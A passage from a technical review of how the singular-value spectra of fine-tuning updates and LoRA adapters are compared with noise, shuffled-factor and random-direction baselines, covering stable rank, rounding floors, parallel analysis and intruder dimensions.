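| Effective rank | 0.928 | 0.816 | 12% | 17% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.716 | 0.541 | 24% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 0.754 | 0.381 | 49% | 78% |
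| Stable rank | 0.436 | 0.097 | 78% | 93% |

Across the instruction, Wikipedia, code and DPO runs, the threshold count was 2–5% lower than for noise, and the stable rank was 78–94% lower. An analyst would call these updates almost random from the threshold count alone, but highly structured from the stable rank alone.

Both descriptions are correct, as an example with one planted direction shows. Adding a direction of strength 800 to the 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix gives a top singular value of about 805, which holds 3.7% of the energy. The stable rank drops from 1,024 to 27, but the 90% energy rank falls only from about 2,090 to 2,070, since nearly all the energy is still spread over the other 4,095 directions. The threshold count falls from 98.7% to 92% of the maximum, and only because the cutoff rises with σ₁.

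In the trained updates, too, a handful of directions stand out, but the many weak ones together account for most of the energy. In the Qwen instruction update, the top direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. Other directions are strong too, since leaving out the top one raises the stable rank only to 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise without its own top direction.

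Altaf places three of the measures in one family, Rₜ = (Σpᵢᵗ)^(1/(1−t)), where pᵢ is again the share of energy in direction i. Order t = 0 counts the nonzero directions, t = 2 is the participation ratio, and very large t gives the stable rank. The gap to noise grows with t until about t = 8 and then levels off. Any spectrum with a larger share of its energy in the top directions than noise would show this pattern, so Altaf treats it as a warning about the choice of measure, not a discovery about fine-tuning. Raising the cutoff of the threshold count from 1% to 10% of σ₁ also widens the gap for the Qwen instruction update, from 2% below noise to 18% below.

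The averages also hide large differences between parts of the network. In Qwen, the stable rank of the update is 8 times lower than that of noise for the attention query matrices, but only about 2 times lower for the value matrices in the same layers.

### Earlier comparisons with noise

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) had already compared updates with random matrices in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on language-understanding tasks and plotted the update's singular values at several points in training, next to a Marchenko-Pastur curve. The updates' spectra quickly became far more concentrated than the curve. But the plot divides every singular value by the largest one, so a single strong direction lowers all the other plotted values, much as it lowers the stable rank.

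Their compression results are more informative about the tail. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the fully fine-tuned model scored 90.1%. Keeping only the top 8 directions of each update gave 83.7%, the top 64 gave 89.6%, and the top 256 gave 90.1%, so directions well down the spectrum contribute to this task. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the top 8 directions were nearly enough, giving 95.4% against 96.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

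A year later, Biderman, Portes and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and measured the 90% energy rank of the updates. Even at the earliest checkpoint, this rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. In one 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix, it was about 2,000 for the pretrained weights, and the update had a similar spectrum. The quarter-circle law gives about 2,090 for pure noise of this size. By this measure the update is close to noise, but the planted direction of strength 800 changed the measure by only 1%, so the measure could hardly have detected strong directions at the top of the spectrum.

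They also argued that the spectrum of the fine-tuned weights is not unusual, because adding weak Gaussian noise to a matrix gives a similar result. Their illustration adds one 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix, scaled by 0.1, to another. The sum again has independent Gaussian entries, with variance 1.01 instead of 1, so its singular values are about 0.5% larger. This shows that a small update can leave the spectrum of the full weights almost unchanged, but not that the update itself resembles noise, because a structured update of the same size could change the spectrum just as little. Their main conclusion, that full fine-tuning on code does not produce low-rank updates, is compatible with Altaf's results.

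### Harder references than noise

The pretrained weights are a stricter reference than noise because their spectra are already much more concentrated, with an average stable rank of 0.178 of the maximum in Qwen and 0.140 in SmolLM2. The instruction, Wikipedia and code updates are more concentrated still, at 0.093–0.097 in Qwen and 0.020–0.034 in SmolLM2. This difference is better evidence of concentration than the comparison with noise, but it doesn't appear everywhere. In Qwen's down-projection matrices, which form the second half of each feed-forward block, the instruction update and the pretrained weights are about equally concentrated.

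A mix-up with the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, provided an even harder test. Its developers released a base version and an instruction-tuned one, but Altaf found that the cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00 in all 112 matrices, so the tuned model can't have been trained from the main base release. A mid-training checkpoint published on a separate branch had a similarity of 0.995 to the tuned model and was evidently the real starting point.

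The difference between the two unrelated files nevertheless looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Its stable rank was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for noise. Subtracting one trained matrix from an unrelated one keeps the strong directions of both, so the result is concentrated even though no training process produced it. The spectrum can't reveal this mistake, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights can, and it takes little computation.

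### Released models and rounding

Altaf repeated the measurements on thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Seven paired a base model with its instruction-tuned version, three paired successive stages of OLMo 2's post-training, and three paired a math or code specialist with its base. The threshold count was between 91% and 99% of the maximum, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. Matrices averaged between 22 and 243 singular values above the largest expected from Gaussian noise with the same energy.

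These pairs show that the pattern also occurs outside small experiments. They are less useful for identifying its cause, because the recipes differ in many ways. The code specialist built on Qwen2.5-0.5B has a more concentrated update than the instruction-tuned version, while both specialists built on Qwen2.5-1.5B have less concentrated ones. Instruction tuning did not stand out in Altaf's own runs either, which held the amount of training fixed.

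Some released updates also contain rounding noise from how the weights were saved. Developers usually save weights in bf16, a format with 8 significant bits. For weights near 0.02, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A smaller change can disappear or become a full step, and the difference between two saved checkpoints contains the rounding errors of both. If every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix were near 0.02, these errors would act like noise with σ of about 0.00005 and a Marchenko-Pastur edge of about 0.0064. Any singular value of the difference below that edge could then come from rounding alone.

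Altaf simulated the rounding errors for each pair and called their largest singular value the rounding floor. By Weyl's inequality, an error matrix can raise a singular value by no more than the error's own largest singular value, so rounding alone can't produce a direction whose singular value is above the floor. Altaf also checked more directly by counting the entries of the update that were exactly zero, where both files store the same number.

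| Update | Stable rank | Same, noise | Singular values above noise edge, per matrix | Share above rounding floor | Entries exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 0.280 | 0.434 | 22 | 97% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.051 | 0.432 | 100 | 78% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 0.082 | 0.373 | 243 | 97% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.012 | 0.336 | 114 | 13% | 38.8% |
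| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 0.013 | 0.336 | 99 | 3% | 51.6% |

Rounding hardly matters for most pairs, but it matters more for the last two OLMo stages because they changed the weights by less than half a percent. By the threshold count, the reinforcement learning update uses 92% of its directions, but only 3%, or about 60 of 2,048, are above the rounding floor. That is fewer than the 99 above the noise edge, so some of the apparent outliers might also be rounding error. The simulation probably overstates the problem because it treats the errors in the two files as independent, when a weight that barely moves gets nearly the same error in both. Altaf draws no conclusions about preference training from these two stages.

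Rounding can distort an update more during training than in storage. Altaf's first experiments kept the weights in bf16 throughout, and 77–98% of the weights never changed, and the measured "update" was mostly an artifact. The final runs kept the weights in 32-bit precision, and at most one in 100,000 stayed the same. Adapter files avoid the storage problem because they hold B and A separately. But if someone merges an adapter into bf16 weights and later recovers ΔW by subtraction, the result will contain rounding noise and can have far more than r nonzero singular values.

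### Is the bulk really noise?

A singular value above the edge is evidence against pure noise. Some methods also treat every singular value inside the bulk as noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) classifies the singular values of trained weights this way. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, apply the idea to full-size updates. They model ΔW as a low-rank signal plus independent noise and discard every singular value below a threshold slightly above the edge.

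The edge depends on σ, and estimating σ from the total energy gives too high a value when there are strong directions. If the 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix also contains ten directions of strength 1,280, the energy nearly doubles and the estimated edge rises from 128 to 180, so outliers between 128 and 180 would be missed. Abro and Tahir instead fit σ to the median singular value, which a few strong directions barely affect. In one 8,192 × 3,072 matrix of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of the 3,072 singular values exceeded their threshold.

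They report that the spectrum of this update matches the Marchenko-Pastur law by 93.1%, meaning that the observed and predicted cumulative distributions differ by up to 6.9 percentage points. Pure noise of this size would normally match to well within one point, because the singular values of a random matrix are very evenly spaced. The update's spectrum is therefore roughly noise-like in shape but departs clearly from the law.

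It is also unclear where independent noise in an update would come from. In a pretrained weight matrix, part of the bulk may be left over from the random initialization. Even there, *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) presents signal plus independent noise as a modeling device rather than a description of trained networks. In ΔW, the initialization cancels out, so the remaining noise comes from rounding and accumulated gradient noise, which takes on the structure of the inputs.

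Removing the bulk has mixed effects. Across 14 fine-tuned models, Abro and Tahir's method kept 97% of the accuracy on the target task and undid 81% of the damage that fine-tuning had done on other benchmarks. This is good evidence that much of the bulk was unnecessary for the task. But the method kept only 73% of the gains from fine-tuning on other benchmarks. Removing pure noise would be unlikely to lose the rest, so the bulk probably contained something useful as well. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), which uses a noise edge to sort the directions of optimizer steps, likewise cautions that the edge does not separate signal from noise exactly and does not justify discarding what lies below it.

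Trained weights can also depart from the law at the lower end. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that some rectangular weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B had singular values below s₋, where noise should have none. The input directions for these values often lined up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, which is hard to explain if the input directions were random.

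Staats and colleagues also removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT's weight matrices. Removing them before fine-tuning on a question-answering task barely changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterward reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on these weak directions. This result is about the full weights W + ΔW, so it doesn't imply that the small singular values of ΔW matter. The effect of a weak direction in the full weights could come largely from a comparatively strong part of the update.

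## Random and permuted factors as references for rank-limited adapters

The Marchenko-Pastur law applies to matrices whose entries are independent random numbers, which rules out adapter updates. In a 4,096 × 4,096 update of nominal rank 16, the two thin factors B and A determine every entry, so the entries depend on one another even if both factors are pure noise.

Suppose the entries of B and A are independent standard Gaussians and γ = 1. Each entry of BA is then a sum of 16 products and has standard deviation 4, so the Marchenko-Pastur edge is 4 × 128 = 512. But the 16 nonzero singular values of BA are all near 4,096, eight times the edge. An analyst who applied the full-matrix law would find 16 strong outliers in an adapter that contains only noise.

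The simplest random reference that keeps the rank limit multiplies two random factors with the same shapes as B and A.

### Why random factors give a flat spectrum

The squared nonzero singular values of BA are the eigenvalues of the r × r matrix (BᵀB)(AAᵀ). Each diagonal entry of BᵀB is the squared length of a column of B, which is a sum of m squared Gaussian numbers and so is close to m. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different columns. Its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so its typical size is √m. For m = 4,096, the diagonal entries are near 4,096 and the off-diagonal entries are around 64, or 1.6% as large. The columns of B are therefore almost perpendicular and almost equally long, as are the rows of A. So BᵀB is close to m times the identity, AAᵀ is close to n times the identity, and every nonzero singular value of BA is close to √(mn).

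Gordon's theorem, a standard result given in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), limits how far the singular values of each factor can spread. For an m × r Gaussian matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1, the expected smallest and largest singular values both lie between √m − √r and √m + √r, which is 60 to 68 when m = 4,096 and r = 16. *Fast Randomized Numerical Rank Estimation* (Meier and Nakatsukasa, 2021) also gives a bound on rare deviations, which implies that the largest singular value exceeds 71 with a probability of at most about 1%. For two such factors, the nonzero singular values of BA lie between the product of the factors' smallest singular values and the product of their largest, so they will typically stay between 3,600 and 4,624.

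The actual range is narrower, because the directions that A and B stretch most are unrelated. Divided by mn, the squared singular values lie roughly between 1 − 2√(r/m + r/n) and 1 + 2√(r/m + r/n). For r = 16, after a small correction for the size of the matrix, the largest is about 1.17. The total energy is about 16mn, so the stable rank is about 16/1.17 = 13.7, and the top direction holds 7.3% of the energy, compared with 6.25% if all 16 were equal. A power law fitted to values this close together would have a very steep slope. At r = 64, the stable rank is about 46, which is 72% of the nominal rank, compared with 86% at r = 16, so the spectrum is flat only when r is far below m and n.

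Comparing absolute sizes also requires the right scale. If the random factors have the same energies as the trained B and A, the singular values of their product are all near γ‖B‖‖A‖/r, where ‖·‖ is the square root of a matrix's energy.

### Trained adapters rarely look like this

Most trained adapters have singular spectra that are far from flat. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on commonsense reasoning tasks with adapters of nominal rank 32, and the stable rank was close to 1 in many layers. In one feed-forward matrix it was 1.06, so the top direction held 94% of the energy. Random factors of that shape would have a stable rank of about 26. *PoLAR* also reports similarly low values in officially released LoRA weights.

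Lion and colleagues interpret the low values as wasted capacity. Their alternative writes the update as two matrices with perpendicular columns and a small r × r matrix between them. It raised the update's stable rank in the same feed-forward matrix to 5.49 and improved benchmark results, which supports their view that a more even spectrum can help. But 5.49 is still far below 26, so the improved adapter's stable rank would also fall below the random-factor null.

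Rejecting this null is weak evidence about what an adapter learned. In the earlier calculation with uninformative labels, r = 16 and half of the input energy in one direction, the adapter had a stable rank of about 1.9, compared with 13.7 for random factors. That difference would give the smallest p-value that the number of draws allows. Random factors also don't represent an untrained adapter, whose update is zero.

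An adapter can also be trained successfully and still have about the same effective rank as random factors. The adapters of nominal rank 8 that Kang and colleagues trained with Muon kept an effective rank close to 8, as random factors do. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Park and Lee reduced every entry of B and A to its sign and learned one scale for each weight matrix. They prove that with random signs, the participation ratio (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ² approaches r as the matrix grows. After 3,000 training steps on instruction data, the ratio for their adapters was 15.9 out of 16 on Qwen2.5-7B and 16.0 on LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 8.1 and 8.4 for adapters with ordinary 16-bit factors.

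The binary adapters still worked well. On Qwen2.5-7B they averaged 66.5 to 66.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 63.7 for the 16-bit adapters. Some of this lead may come from disturbing the base model less, since its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. The scores are therefore not a clean measure of how much the binary adapters learned. The spectra don't show this either, because across 960 trained sign matrices the largest singular value stayed within 5% of its value for random signs. Whatever training stored in those signs must be in the directions of the update rather than its singular values.

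### Parallel analysis

A version of this problem arises in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables, such as students' scores on different tests, by a few hidden factors. The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. In 1965 John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which compares the singular values of the data with those of simulated data that have the same variances but no correlations between variables.

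*Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the procedure as sequential. The analyst keeps the top factor if its singular value exceeds a chosen percentile of the simulated top values, then compares the second singular value with the simulated second values, and so on until one fails. Horn used the mean of the simulated values as the cutoff, and later users often chose the 95th percentile. Buja and Eyuboglu's popular 1992 version replaces simulation with shuffling. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) specifies a separate permutation for each column of the data, so each variable keeps its values but loses its relation to the others. If an observed singular value must exceed its counterpart in all of 19 shuffles, pure noise passes about one time in 20.

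A very strong factor can hide weaker ones. Shuffling breaks up the strong factor but leaves its energy in the matrix as noise, which raises the cutoff for every later factor. Dobriban and Owen counter this "shadowing" with deflation, which estimates each accepted factor, subtracts it and tests what remains. But each subtraction lowers the next cutoff, so one acceptance can lead to another until too many factors are accepted. On human genetic data, they judged that parallel analysis chose too many factors both with and without deflation, and that a stricter cutoff was more accurate but conservative. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of existing versions of parallel analysis.

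Shuffling also fails when some entries are noisier than others, because it moves noisy values to places where the noise was low. In *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) give an example with uneven noise where permutation selects eleven components although only one is real. They instead flip the sign of each entry at random, which breaks up the signal but leaves the size of every entry in place. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, using T sets of flips and setting the cutoff at the largest singular value of the flipped matrices limits the false-positive rate to 1/(T + 1), or 5% for T = 19.

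Neither method works on the entries of an adapter's ΔW, because both remove the rank limit. For a 4,096 × 4,096 update, the cutoff falls at about 0.1% of the total energy. All 16 directions of the random-factor adapter exceed it, since each holds about 6%. The guarantee for sign flips also doesn't apply, because the entries of BA are not independent.

### The Gavish-Donoho threshold

Another common cutoff serves a different purpose, reconstructing a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, showed that for an n × n matrix with noise of standard deviation σ, keeping only the singular values above (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.31√n σ, gives the smallest squared error. With n = 4,096 and σ = 1, the cutoff is 148, above the noise edge of 128.

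The gap exists because keeping a real direction can make the reconstruction worse. A planted direction of strength 80 produces an outlier at 131.2, and its singular vectors each have a squared cosine of 0.36 with the planted ones. Dropping it gives a squared error of 80² = 6,400, while keeping it gives 131.2² + 80² − 2 × 131.2 × 80 × 0.36, or about 16,100. The two errors are equal at a planted strength of √3 × 64, or about 111, where the outlier lies exactly at the cutoff. A singular value between 128 and 148 may therefore be good evidence of a real direction and still make the reconstruction worse if kept.

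When the noise level σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the cutoff at 2.858 times the median singular value. In a 4,096 × 4,096 adapter update of nominal rank 16, the median is zero, so the cutoff is also zero and the rule keeps every nonzero singular value. Taking the median of only the 16 nonzero values gives a more plausible cutoff, but the factor 2.858 is derived from the quarter-circle distribution of singular values in full-matrix noise and has no justification for the 16 nonzero singular values of a product of two low-rank factors.

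### A significance test for adapters

Ahnouch and Elaachak adapted parallel analysis to LoRA. For each weight matrix, their procedure has these steps:

1. Compute ΔW = γBA from the adapter file, and find its singular values.
2. Generate null adapters by a stated method, such as shuffling the factors.
3. Compare the top singular value with the top values of the null adapters, and calculate the add-one p-value.
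4. Remove the top component, apply the same deflation to the null adapters, and test the next one. Continue through all r components.
5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values, either within each matrix or across the whole collection.

For one matrix, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a level of 10% finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10k/r, and retains the components with the k smallest p-values. If r = 8 and the p-values are 0.001, 0.02 and six values above 0.1, the first two limits are 0.0125 and 0.025, so it retains two components. Ahnouch and Elaachak caution that deflation makes each test depend on the previous ones. They describe the result as empirically calibrated, without a proven limit on false discoveries.

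Deflation helps against shadowing only if the null is rebuilt afterwards. Suppose an adapter has singular values 40, 3 and fourteen 1s, and its two factors share the energy equally, so that ‖B‖² and ‖A‖² both equal the sum of the singular values, 57. If shuffling makes the factors behave like random ones, the null singular values are all near 57/16, or 3.6. Removing the top component from each null adapter leaves fifteen values near 3.6, so the observed 3 is still below the null and fails the test. If the analyst instead builds new factors from the remainder and shuffles those, the null values are near 17/15, or 1.1, and the 3 passes easily.

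When adjacent singular values are nearly equal, the data hardly determine their individual directions, because rotating the pair fits almost as well. For this case, Ahnouch and Elaachak propose a block test, which groups neighbors that differ by less than 10% and tests their combined energy. In the random-factor adapter, neighboring values differ by about 1%, so all 16 would form a single block. The published audit instead tests components one at a time.

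The simulations that support the method, including the earlier comparison of cutoffs, use full 128 × 128 matrices. In another simulation, the matrix contained four planted directions of strength 30, 18, 12 and 8.5, and only the weakest was below the detection threshold of 11.3. The sequential procedure retained the two strongest in every run, the third in 35% of runs and the weakest in 2%.

The earlier tests on heavy-tailed, correlated and uneven noise showed that the procedure can fail badly. When the rows varied more in some directions than in others, it retained an average of 3.6 components from matrices that contained none. The tests help check the p-values and the selection rule, and they are why the audit does not rely on full-matrix Gaussian noise. But they don't show that shuffled factors are a sound replacement, because no simulation used a product BA.

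### The audit of public adapters

Ahnouch and Elaachak applied the procedure to 684 weight matrices from 26 public adapters for models in the RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, FLAN-T5, Whisper and LLaMA families. The procedure kept a median of one component per matrix, while a rule that keeps enough components for 95% of the energy kept a median of three. The table shows some of the adapters, including four with different nominal ranks trained on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

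| Adapter | Nominal rank | Median components retained | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC | 8 | 1 | 0.001 |
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC | 16 | 1 | 0.001 |
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC | 64 | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| RoBERTa-base, text classification | 4 | 0 | 0.026 |
| RoBERTa-base, comma placement | 16 | 4 | 0.001 |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction tuning | 16 | 3 | 0.001 |

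The main conclusion is that the number of statistically surprising components is usually far below the nominal rank, which agrees with the low stable ranks that Lion and colleagues found. This count describes the spectra better than it measures what each task required. It did not distinguish between the ten FLAN-T5 adapters, which all had a median of one even though they were trained on ten different language tasks.

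The number of surprising components also differs from the number of useful ones. An adapter with 16 equally strong and necessary directions would match a flat null, and the test would retain none of them. The binary adapters of Park and Lee come close to this case. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also computes p-values for LoRA components, but its null is that a component is large enough to keep, so a small p-value is a reason to delete the component rather than retain it, as in the audit.

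Ahnouch and Elaachak checked task performance once, on 24 examples from RTE, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The full adapter got 18 right. Keeping only the components that passed the test in each matrix, about 13% of the total rank, also gave 18, while the 95% energy rule kept about 26% and gave 16. The two-answer difference could easily be chance, as they acknowledge. At most, the check suggests that many directions in this adapter were unnecessary for those examples.

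### What the shuffle could be

The audit's main null is a "factor-channel shuffle", which Ahnouch and Elaachak name but do not define. An adapter has r channels, each made of one column of B and the matching row of A. Several operations could have this name, and they test different things.

If the shuffle moves each column of B together with the matching row of A, the product BA sums the same r terms in a different order, so ΔW does not change. Reordering the rows of B or the columns of A does change ΔW, but it only relabels outputs or inputs, so the singular values stay the same. With any of these operations, every null adapter ties with the observed one and every p-value is 1. The audit has many p-values of 0.001, so it must have used a different operation.

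Another possibility is re-pairing, which matches the columns of B with the wrong rows of A. There are r! ways to pair r columns with r rows, including the original. For r = 1, the original is the only pairing, so the p-value is always 1, as in the table. For r = 4, there are 24 pairings, and about 1/24 of the random draws will reproduce the observed adapter, so the p-value of a top component should be at least about 0.042, apart from luck in the draws. The smallest value in the audit's twelve rank-4 matrices was 0.026. If each matrix gave one chance at so low a value, the probability of seeing one among twelve would be about 4%. For r = 8, there are 40,320 pairings, enough for a p-value of 0.001. Re-pairing fits the pattern reasonably well, but these numbers can't confirm it.

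If this was the null, the result for r = 4 is hard to interpret, because a lone component needs a p-value of at most 0.10/4 = 0.025, and 24 pairings would almost never produce one that small. More draws would not help, because they would only repeat the same 24 pairings.

Re-pairing also has little to do with whether the spectrum is steep. If A has barely moved, its rows are still nearly perpendicular and equally long, so exchanging them hardly affects the singular values. An adapter with 90% of its energy in one direction could then have an unremarkable p-value. Once A has moved, the optimizer itself can make the original pairing special. Under gradient flow, the gradients γGAᵀ for B and γBᵀG for A make BᵀB and AAᵀ change at the same rate. Since B starts at zero,

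AAᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + BᵀB

throughout training, whatever the labels are.

For example, let r = 2, and suppose the rows of A₀ are perpendicular with length 1 and the trained B has perpendicular columns of lengths 2 and 1. By the formula, the rows of A then have squared lengths 5 and 2. The original pairing has singular values 2√5 ≈ 4.5 and √2 ≈ 1.4, while the exchanged pairing has 2√2 ≈ 2.8 and √5 ≈ 2.2. The original has the larger top value because the longer column of B grew together with the longer row of A, which would also happen with random labels. Adam does not preserve the formula exactly, so the effect in public adapters may be weaker or less regular.

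### Shuffling the entries

The shuffle could instead move individual entries within B and within A, but then rank-1 adapters cannot be tested. With r = 1, the only singular value is γ‖B‖‖A‖, and reordering entries or flipping their signs leaves both norms unchanged. Every null value therefore equals the observed one, and p = 1 regardless of what the adapter learned. Either entry shuffling or re-pairing would produce the zero in the first row of the audit table, so the MRPC comparison has only three informative points, at ranks 8, 16 and 64.

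At higher ranks, many pairs of factors give the same update, and the result of shuffling depends on which pair the adapter file contains. The table shows three ways to store a large update matrix with γ = 1, r = 2 and singular values 9 and 1, assuming that the entries of its singular vectors u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ average about zero. An analyst can shuffle the entries within each column of B and each row of A, or across each whole factor. Either way, the columns of B become almost perpendicular to each other, as do the rows of A, so their lengths determine the null spectrum.

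| Stored factors | Null spectrum, shuffling within channels | Null spectrum, shuffling whole factors |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced: columns 3u₁, u₂ and rows 3v₁, v₂ | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Balanced, then rotated by 45° | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Unbalanced: columns 18u₁, u₂ and rows ½v₁, v₂ | 9, 1 | 10.1, 10.1 |

All three files produce the same ΔW and the same model behavior. Shuffling within channels makes the top value of 9 highly significant for the rotated file but gives it a p-value of about one half for the other two. Shuffling whole factors makes it significant for both balanced files and far from significant for the unbalanced one.

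The choice of factors is not entirely arbitrary for an adapter saved directly after training, because its random A₀ usually mixes the strong directions across channels, as in the rotated case. Public adapters from ordinary LoRA training may therefore be fairly comparable with one another. The difficulty is greater for adapters extracted from a full-size update or compressed to a lower rank by singular value decomposition. Their factors usually hold one singular direction per channel, so shuffling within channels reproduces the observed spectrum almost exactly.

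*Same Function, Different Gradients* recommends converting paired factors to a standard balanced form before measuring anything. For adapters, the singular value decomposition in *W2T* gives all equivalent pairs the same form, apart from sign flips and rotations among equal singular values. Giving each factor the square root of every singular value makes ‖B‖² and ‖A‖² both equal the sum of the singular values. Shuffling all the entries within each factor then produces a null whose singular values are all close to the mean of the original ones.

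This makes the p-value reproducible, but it also reduces the test to comparing the top singular value with the average. For r = 16 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the top component is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds the average singular value by about 10%. An analyst can check that from the spectrum without shuffling anything.

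## Random directions as a reference for the merged weights

Simulated and shuffled factors test the adapter's update on its own, but a model uses the update only in combination with the pretrained weights W. An update that barely changes one layer can reorder the leading singular directions of another. Some published findings therefore concern the singular values and vectors of the merged matrix W + γBA, and testing them requires a baseline that takes W into account.

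### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the leading singular vectors still closely matched pretrained ones. After LoRA, some matched none of the pretrained vectors, and Shuttleworth and colleagues called these intruder dimensions. To find them, they computed the cosine between each of the leading output directions of the merged matrix, usually the top ten, and every output direction of W. A direction is an intruder if its largest cosine is below a cutoff, such as 0.5.

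The singular vectors of a full-rank 4,096 × 4,096 pretrained matrix span the whole space, so every direction, including an intruder, is a combination of them. An equal combination of five of them has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each, and would count as an intruder. For a random direction, the largest of the 4,096 cosines is typically only about 0.06.

Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, object that the cosines can change even when the network has learned and forgotten nothing. Reordering its hidden units, with matching changes in the next layer, can lower the cosines without changing the outputs. The paper instead defines an intruder as a direction almost entirely outside the span of W's strongest singular vectors, but reordering can move that span too. The objection also matters little for adapters, because fine-tuning starts from W and is unlikely to reorder the hidden units.

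A more serious problem is that intruders may appear without any learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a single random direction to W should create an intruder if that direction's strength exceeds W's largest singular value.

### The random-direction null

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar develop this idea into a null for each layer. The null keeps the measured singular values of W and the strength of the update's top direction, γσ₁(BA), but gives the update random directions. It predicts how strong the update must be to produce an intruder. To compare this prediction with a trained adapter, they scale the adapter's update by an increasing factor s until an intruder appears in W + sγBA. The adapter as trained has s = 1.

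Consider an update with one direction, θuvᵀ, where θ is its strength. An exact equation gives the new singular values from those of W and the overlaps of u and v with W's singular vectors. If u is random in n dimensions, each squared overlap is about 1/n, and likewise for v. The terms that depend on the signs of the overlaps cancel. This leaves a condition that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived for large random matrices:

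D(λ) = 1/θ², where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z] and φ(z) = (1/k) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²).

Here λ is the new singular value, the σᵢ are the singular values of W, k is the smaller side of the matrix, and c is the smaller side divided by the larger. For a square matrix, c = 1 and D is just φ². Above the largest singular value of W, D falls steadily toward zero, so a stronger update gives a larger λ. The critical strength θ̄ is the one at which λ just clears the spectrum:

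θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), and therefore s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA)),

where z₀ is a point slightly above the spectrum. An analyst can compute θ̄ from W before any training, but s* also requires the adapter's top singular value. If W were pure noise, θ̄ would be close to the classical outlier threshold.

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has one isolated singular value of 640, and the rest follow the quarter circle for noise, up to 128. Let z₀ be 1% above the largest singular value, at 646.4. The noise-like values contribute 1/640 to φ and the isolated one about 1/52,000, so θ̄ is about 632. If the adapter's strength γσ₁(BA) is 128, then s* = 632/128 = 4.9. By this calculation, the update would have to be about five times stronger to produce an intruder.

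### Where to stand above the spectrum

The prediction is badly wrong in this example. With random directions, an update of strength 128 already produces a singular value of about 160, as it would in the pure noise matrix. This value is far below 640 but above every other singular value, so its direction ranks second in the merged matrix and counts as an intruder.

The calculation fails because it finds when a new direction passes the largest singular value, but a new direction only has to rank in the top ten to count as an intruder. Xie and Alanwar therefore also compute a "bulk edge" version, which first removes isolated large singular values and places z₀ just above the rest. In the example, z₀ becomes 129.3, θ̄ falls to about 74, and s* falls to 0.58, so the adapter as trained is well past the threshold. As they had planned, their main results still use the full edge, with z₀ above the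 largest singular value.

The distance of z₀ from the edge is also a choice. At the edge itself, one term of φ is infinite and θ̄ is zero. Xie and Alanwar vary the distance from 0.01% to 3% of the top singular value and divide the largest θ̄ by the smallest. They would treat the prediction as meaningless if the median of this ratio across layers exceeded 10. For a matrix whose singular values all equal 1, θ̄ = z₀ − 1/z₀, which rises from 0.0002 to 0.059, a ratio of about 300. Such a matrix has no real threshold, because any update, however weak, produces an outlier.

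The median ratio was 2.2 to 2.4 in five models that predict the next word, and 3.4 to 4.3 in a mixture-of-experts model and an encoder-decoder. Xie and Alanwar describe the narrow range among the first five as a regularity of pretrained spectra, but matrix size might explain much of it. The made-up matrix has a ratio of 2.3 (θ̄ runs from 287 to 650), while the same spectrum in a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix gives 3.5, because an isolated singular value has a larger effect when there are fewer others.

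### The test on trained adapters

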